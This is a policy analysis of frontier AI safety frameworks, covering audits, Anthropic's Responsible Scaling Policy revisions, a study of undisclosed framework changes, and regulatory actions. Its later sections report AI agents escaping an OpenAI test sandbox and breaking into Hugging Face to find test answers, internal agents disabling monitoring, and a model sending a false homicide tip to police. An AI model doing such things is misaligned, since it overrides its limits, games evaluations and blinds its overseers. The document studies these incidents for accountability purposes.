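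Anthropic's history suggests that the step to AAL-2 is worth the money. An AAL-1 auditor with honest documents would have found the late tests of 2024. Finding the weak prompts would probably have required an AAL-2 audit, in which auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests. An AAL-2 auditor might have come across the contractor platforms, but only an AAL-3 audit covers by default everything the company runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an auditor can reach a true conclusion about a company's best-known product while missing a riskier system elsewhere.

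Audits also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each conclusion name the model version, safeguards and uses it covers, and lapse when any of them changes materially. For example, if an engineer replaced Harbeck's filter, any conclusion about the old filter would lapse that day.

### What Illinois and the EU require

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The annual requirement begins on 1 January 2028, and a company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor, according to National Law Review (2026). The attorney general can seek a fine from a company that fails to get an audit.

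Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether a company substantially complies with the act, including the act's requirement that the company follow its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. That is accurate for compliance, but the act doesn't clearly require auditors to judge whether the framework is adequate.

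In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice must arrange independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, including after release, if they can find qualified evaluators. These evaluations test the models, so an evaluator could report that Harbeck's model gives dangerous help with biology without learning whether Harbeck's release committee read the report. The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is reasonable today, but it gives a reluctant company little reason to look hard.

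### Money, access, people and criteria

Under the Illinois act, a company hires its own auditor, so even an auditor with no other financial tie to the company will want the contract again next year. Auditors who took most of their revenue from a few big clients failed badly at Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists other ways to pay auditors, including a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want an honest auditor. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care about the largest disasters. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* does not choose among them. In the meantime, it suggests published contract terms and waiting periods before staff move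 between auditor and client.

It also says auditors should avoid depending on one client. Other professions often see a risk when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If Harbeck paid $2 million for its audit, the auditor would need at least $20 million in total fees to stay within the 10% limit. That is a lot for the specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, and estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier models. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The accounting firms have the staff, so the quickest remedy is probably the partnership that Homewood and colleagues describe, followed by a scheme to accredit auditors.

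Auditors' access still depends mostly on the developer's goodwill, so an auditor that annoys a company may not get to see its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes borrowing a rule from accounting, under which an auditor draws an adverse conclusion when a client withholds records without a good reason. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses the problem. Its formal external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

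*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies give the public short summaries about the models they use internally, and give auditors and regulators the sensitive details, such as how long the models work without supervision. This approach can produce results. The paper reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

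The lack of agreed criteria may be the hardest of these problems. Illinois audits must follow accepted auditing standards, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Such standards cover how an auditor should collect evidence and stay independent, but not how many failed attacks make a biology filter good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no detailed and generally accepted criteria for frontier AI. A group of evaluation organisations published a first standard, AEF-1, in late 2025, but it mostly covers how evaluators should work.

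Homewood and colleagues would first make the frameworks easier to check. Instead of writing that it "may" consult experts, a company could state when it will. After each review, the reviewer could list the promises that were too vague to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a body to audit the auditors, like the one the United States set up for accountants after Enron. It would have the power to set standards and withdraw accreditation. No such body exists for AI. Unless someone else writes the list of controls before January 2028, the first Illinois auditors will have to write their own or use the one the company gives them.

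## Revising a framework

When Harbeck AI, the invented developer, has its first Illinois audit, the auditor will compare what the company did with what it promised in its framework. Harbeck writes the framework, so if a promise proves hard to keep, the company can change it before the audit.

Companies need to revise their frameworks because tests and the rules for testing go out of date. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, because specific methods like this could become outdated as research moved on.

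However, a company can also revise a rule because it will soon have to meet it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote that limits which threats ASL-3, its stronger security standard, has to cover. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have made it if the old standard had been easy to meet.

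### Legal duties

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu, who summarises both duties, points out that California doesn't define "material modification".

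Neither regime stops a company from loosening its own rules. Under California's deadline, a developer could in principle weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and explain the change four weeks later.

These duties apply to the document a company uses to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a changelog. According to the March 2026 entry, the company revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to fit its "evolving threat models". When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, Anthropic had withdrawn them from the site where they had been hosted, so readers couldn't check whether any of the revised tiers had become weaker.

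### Anthropic's version 3.0

The most disputed revision so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. That commitment included a promise to pause training if a model was becoming too capable for Anthropic's existing security.

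Version 3.0 dropped that promise. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two can differ greatly. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably require controls on the chief executive too. Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and published risk reports.

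The rewrite also replaced the threshold that had given Anthropic the most trouble, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, with a much higher one. According to GovAI, if a model had crossed the original threshold, the old policy would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks.

Anthropic had already softened its pause commitment once. In its 2023 policy, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. From October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could instead approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic said in the changelog that it was maintaining its commitment, and Zhu found no mention of this change there.

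### The argument over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave two main reasons for it. One was that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

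The other reason was that the old policy gave staff a strong incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to halt. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions because of it.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alert others to danger. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it couldn't show that the biological risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that situation might persuade nobody and lose ground to its rivals.

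GovAI published a response by two of its researchers, who were rather negative at first and became more positive as they studied the text. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have hurt it more than publishing an alarming report does. They also worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They think Anthropic's own argument should lead it to push harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

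On the other side, they note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and that the old promise was always conditional. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they consider a promise a company won't keep worse than an honest admission.

I think Karnofsky's argument about incentives is the stronger of his two, but both apply much better to training than to release. A company that stops training falls behind, but it can hold back a finished model and continue its research. Anthropic could have narrowed its promise to withholding a model from the public until its protections were adequate. It did hold back Mythos Preview in April, although its policy didn't require it to.

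The loss of trust is harder to measure. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. In October the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay to Mythos and its aggressive biology filters, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but a written commitment is supposed to let outsiders rely less on their judgment of the company's intentions.

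### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Version 3.0 added two kinds of document to make up for the lost promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Karnofsky thought that difficult but reachable goals had driven the work on biology filters, while the old policy's higher security levels were so far out of reach that they didn't help staff plan.

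In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could get past its own biology and chemistry filters at least as well as anyone in its bug bounty. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran from April to September. The page keeps the goal's original wording, so readers can check whether Anthropic later made the target easier.

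One of the less demanding goals was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic did so by April, then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. The October Roadmap included a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all of its public models and any internal model that it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. In each report, the company has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and review its decisions and broken plans since the last one. If an internal model becomes much riskier between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when the company decides that the model is riskier, which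 could be well after staff begin using it.

This is more than the old policy offered on internal models, and GovAI points out that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The weakness is that Anthropic writes the reports itself, and its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

### After version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in less than five months.

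| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Stricter or looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Slightly looser: Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one new one |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
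| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Looser, because fewer models would cross it |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions; guarantees the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; lets a report describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Mixed |

Version 3.4 was the newest in the collection Zhu assembled around September. Anthropic activated part of the policy in November, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

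On 30 November, Anthropic, which had dropped its pause promise, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

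The announcement supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can act cautiously without having promised to. It also suggests that a promise limited to release would have been manageable. A voluntary pause gives outsiders much less to rely on than a promise, since the company can end it whenever it likes.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Many of these arguments depend on what rivals do, and several frameworks now have rules about this. GovAI traces how Anthropic's clause changed. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could loosen them if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that if it loosened them, it would press the US government to act.

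Before version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic began with strong future protections and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker protections and will raise them in certain cases. In two cases, both involving models past its threshold for automated research, it promises to delay development and deployment if necessary.

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
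- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protections.

Both conditions are hard to meet. If five competitors matter and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a case applies. In the most likely situation, with several close rivals of varying care, neither promise applies. Anthropic also makes a third, milder promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better protection if it costs about the same, but this doesn't necessarily mean delaying anything.

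The competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks allow the companies to loosen their requirements. OpenAI's is easier to check because it applies only after a rival has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and outsiders can see whether that has happened.

A company could use a clause like this more responsibly by naming the rival model, stating which safeguard it is relaxing and restoring that safeguard once the rival catches up. When METR originally proposed such policies in 2023, it also allowed a company to continue because others were racing ahead, but it wanted the company to tell its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe. That admission would make the clause embarrassing to use, which is probably the best protection against overuse.

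### Measuring unannounced changes

Anthropic argued publicly for its biggest change. *Silent Revision*, a study by Zhu, measures how often companies disclose other changes to their frameworks. Zhu collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's account of its changes, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions.

A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who is responsible, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. For each one, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts identified the change clearly, some named only the general topic, and some didn't identify it at all. He calculates two rates:

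- strict silent revision rate = (not identified + topic only) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = not identified ÷ all material changes

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. The other four were xAI's, and Zhu found no account of any of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Clearly identified | Topic only | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
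| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

The strict rate is therefore 252 (118 + 134) of 392, or 64%. The lenient rate is 118 of 392, or 30%.

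Microsoft's changelog has an example of a "topic only" entry. The company used to discuss improving its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the discussions had become less frequent. Meta reported a larger change more clearly, stating that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

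Long explanations of revisions could still miss important changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework was about 14,000 words long but did not identify 27 changes. One of them removed the company's promise to keep a list of worrying abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Hacking had been on that list, and two months later Anthropic had a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it generally.

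Zhu also found that, of 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This percentage makes the revisions look worse than they were because it leaves out 173 new commitments. New and strengthened commitments together total about 250, slightly more than the 230. But counting them equally is also misleading, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for losing a promise to stop.

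Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the topic about as often in both cases, but were less likely to make it clear when a commitment had become weaker. Zhu doesn't claim that they meant to hide anything, and the people who write changelogs may simply be proudest of what they added.

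The study has serious limits. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other language models did most of the checking. Zhu settled the disputed cases himself using his own rules, and no other person coded the texts independently. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% during these checks, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The 64% is therefore more reliable, while the 30% depends heavily on the coder's judgment. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. The study also doesn't compare other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

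Zhu found no improvement after California's law took effect in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law because there are few revisions and some of the documents, such as Anthropic's policy, aren't the ones the companies wrote to comply with it.

### Publishing a change properly

Zhu proposes that the law should require a company to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Suppose Harbeck revises its framework and writes that it has "refined its biology thresholds and review processes". That might well satisfy California. A proper list would look like this:

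| Commitment | Old text | New text | Direction | Effect on past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert line on the planning test | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | Looser | Last year's score of 1.8 would not have delayed the release |
| Attacks on the filter by outside experts | Before release | Before release and after each new bypass method | Stricter | One extra round of tests |
| Review of the filter's risk entry | Monthly | Quarterly | Looser | None known |

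The last column is an addition to Zhu's proposal. It would take little work to fill in and would quickly show whether a company had moved a threshold to just above its latest result.

Harbeck should also publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every addition and deletion. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions since version 2.0. Zhu checked the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries missed or only partly described two. But a redline doesn't show which edits matter. It is also of little use for a complete rewrite like version 3.0, where nearly every line would be marked, so readers need the list of changes most in that case.

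Companies should keep old versions online and give every edit a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as fixing a misspelled name. But Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, which seems to have excluded models that only equal the best ones available. Two copies of "version 1.1" could therefore differ on which models the framework covered.

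Finally, Harbeck could promise that a looser rule won't apply to any model already in testing. This would sometimes force it to follow a rule it now thinks is mistaken, but only for one more release. If Anthropic had made that promise, its May 2025 change to the insider footnote would first have applied to the model after Claude Opus 4.

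## Checking what a framework commits a company to and whether it is kept

A list of changes like Harbeck's shows that a company has revised its wording. Readers still have to work out what each version obliges the company to do and whether the company did it.

### Reading a commitment

A reader can analyze a commitment by asking five questions. Does the verb oblige the company to act ("will") or only allow it to ("may")? Who acts? What triggers the duty? What must happen then? What would release the company from the duty?

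Two current frameworks differ greatly in what they commit a company to. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to commissioning a roughly annual outside review of its "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

| Part | OpenAI on outside experts | Anthropic on outside review |
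|---|---|---|
| Verb | "May", so no duty | A commitment to act |
| Actor | OpenAI, with no named person or team | Anthropic hires the reviewer, who does the work |
| Trigger | None | The calendar |
| Consequence | None | A review, but the passage attaches nothing to a bad finding |
| Exceptions | None needed, because there is no duty | Whether the company's decisions were any good |

A reader can also test a commitment by imagining the evidence that would prove a breach. No evidence could show that OpenAI had failed to do what its sentence says. Anthropic would plainly have broken its promise if two years passed without an outside review, but a review that came two months late would probably not count as a breach, because the promise is loose about timing.

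Loopholes in a commitment are often harder to spot than a "may". Stelling and colleagues found an example in Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, the company wrote that it would update a model's safety case through red-teaming and new threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The verb is weaker, and the sentence doesn't name a person or team to decide what is necessary.

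A single adverb can also create an exception. One version of Meta's framework had a threshold for models that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so Meta's model might never cross it if a rival sold an equally dangerous one. A reservation elsewhere in a framework can also qualify every commitment in it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership makes all final decisions, including decisions to accept the remaining risk.

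### Scoring the text

SaferAI, the research organisation behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, read all twelve company frameworks in this way. The researchers scored each one on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for a subject the company never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment. Statements of what a company "may" do scored lower than statements of what it "will" do. One researcher did the first scoring under each heading, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

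Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. It would, for example, have three provisions that no single company has together: Anthropic's executive risk officer, OpenAI's safety advisory group and the management risk committee of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

Such a company would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on setting tolerances and thresholds, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting existing practices, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Setting thresholds may require new methods, because good ones might not exist yet.

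The weakest areas were quite basic:

- Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for any process to find risks that aren't already on their lists, and none scored above 10%.
- All twelve scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance that an outsider could verify.
- The median score for protections against loss of control was 6%.
- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.
- None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

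The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven researchers to do the grading. Four of the indicators concern frameworks, and they match SaferAI's four headings.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, same index |
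|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings differ only over Meta and Google DeepMind, which SaferAI separated by a single point. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. It concluded that company frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. It found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

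Both assessments need to be read with some care. SaferAI scored what companies wrote, and the scores depend more on whether a provision exists than on how good it is. If Harbeck set its biology threshold at a tenfold improvement instead of a doubling, it could score just as well. The benchmark comes from the paper by Campos and colleagues and adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the scoring, so a low score partly means that a company didn't follow SaferAI's own template. SaferAI discloses in the study that it also helped write the G42 framework, which came third.

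Some of the texts are also out of date. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and others have since revised their frameworks. Not every change would lower a score. For example, Anthropic's current policy lets formal external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential.

The institute's panel worked from newer evidence, but each member chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The overall grades also depend partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The framework grade is therefore better than the overall grade for judging frameworks.

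### Promises kept, missed and disputed

The easiest promise to check is the one companies made at Seoul to publish a framework. Twelve developers kept it, and Stelling and colleagues name six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In mid-2026 the index still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

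Anthropic made a more demanding promise, to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, and kept it when it published one for Claude Opus 4.6.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The company's draft framework had also contained specific thresholds for hacking, which Grok 4's test results exceeded. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI could fairly argue that a draft doesn't bind anyone. But a company that drops a threshold a month after releasing a model that would have crossed it has made the threshold useless as a warning.

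The best-documented dispute is over what triggers a framework's safeguards. In February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that category. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a high cyber risk calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

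OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

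The Midas Project has the stronger argument on timing. OpenAI may well have meant the framework to be read this way, but it published that interpretation only when it needed it. The exception also rested on an ability that OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. For biological weapons, the company had treated that kind of uncertainty as a reason to add safeguards, but here it did the opposite. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect what OpenAI said about its compliance, but the excuse doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

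California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could not itself sue OpenAI for non-compliance, because the act lets only the attorney general seek penalties and gives private parties no right to sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face attack

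In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The only way out of the test environment was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in it and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

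OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention. It also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was hurt, and KQED notes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Before the bill passed, legislators also narrowed some of its categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that the law was strong but the work wasn't finished. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53.

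A later disclosure is harder to classify. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is close to the one internal risk that OpenAI's legal framework covers, a model getting around oversight. If an agent had used deception to do this outside a test, and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI would have had to tell the state. The public can't check whether it filed a report, because these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

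### What regulators have done

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging staff from raising safety concerns.

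OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims in the state's suit: public nuisance and violation of the Unfair Competition Law, an older statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state is not suing for SB 53 penalties. It wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Counting 80 incidents once each would make that $200,000 per defendant, compared with a maximum of $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53, though a court could count the violations quite differently. The larger threat to OpenAI is probably the state's request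 for court orders that would change how it works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

California doesn't appear to have brought a penalty case under SB 53 yet. The most serious state action against a frontier developer has instead used the Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't mention AI frameworks. That law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly, anonymised summary of incidents from January 2027.

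In August, fifteen other states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Separate suits by the Florida Attorney General's Office and a group of eight states mostly concern ChatGPT's effects on children and other users, which frontier frameworks generally don't cover.

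The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after gaining its enforcement powers in August, but a request doesn't mean it has found a breach. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks in the EU than in California, because they may see only a summary of a framework.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an investigation in the summer and sent legal demands for documents to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior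 executives under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that one of Anthropic's models had already sent a false tip about a homicide to law enforcement in Philadelphia.

The FTC cannot enforce SB 53 and has no frontier AI statute of its own, but it can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case would depend mainly on what the company had promised, while an unfairness case would depend on whether it took reasonable precautions, regardless of its promises.

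### How a framework becomes evidence

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The agency has long applied this test to broken promises in privacy policies, and a safety framework is a similar document.

Suppose Harbeck's sales page tells hospitals that the company never releases a model until its biology filter blocks 99% of expert attacks, "as set out in our safety framework". Harbeck then releases a model whose filter blocks only 96%. The sales page and the framework show what the company claimed. The test logs, which the FTC can demand, show that the claim was false, and the release committee's minutes may show that senior staff knew.

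The hardest part would be showing that customers cared, since few people read a safety framework before using a chatbot. A hospital's questions about the filter before it signed a contract would be much better evidence, which may be one reason the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as safety records.

Wording also matters when judging whether a company has deceived its customers. A claim about the present ("our filter blocks 99% of attacks") is easy to test against the facts. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or goes on advertising it after abandoning it, but one missed deadline proves neither. A statement that the company "may" do something is nearly useless as evidence. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, if reasonable customers could read a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. OpenAI's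 defence of its cyber rule might therefore be weaker under this policy than under SB 53, though the FTC would have to show that customers, and not only watchdogs, had read the rule the stricter way.

In California's similar suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A court can compare such assurances with what staff did, whether the company made them in a blog post, an interview or a framework.

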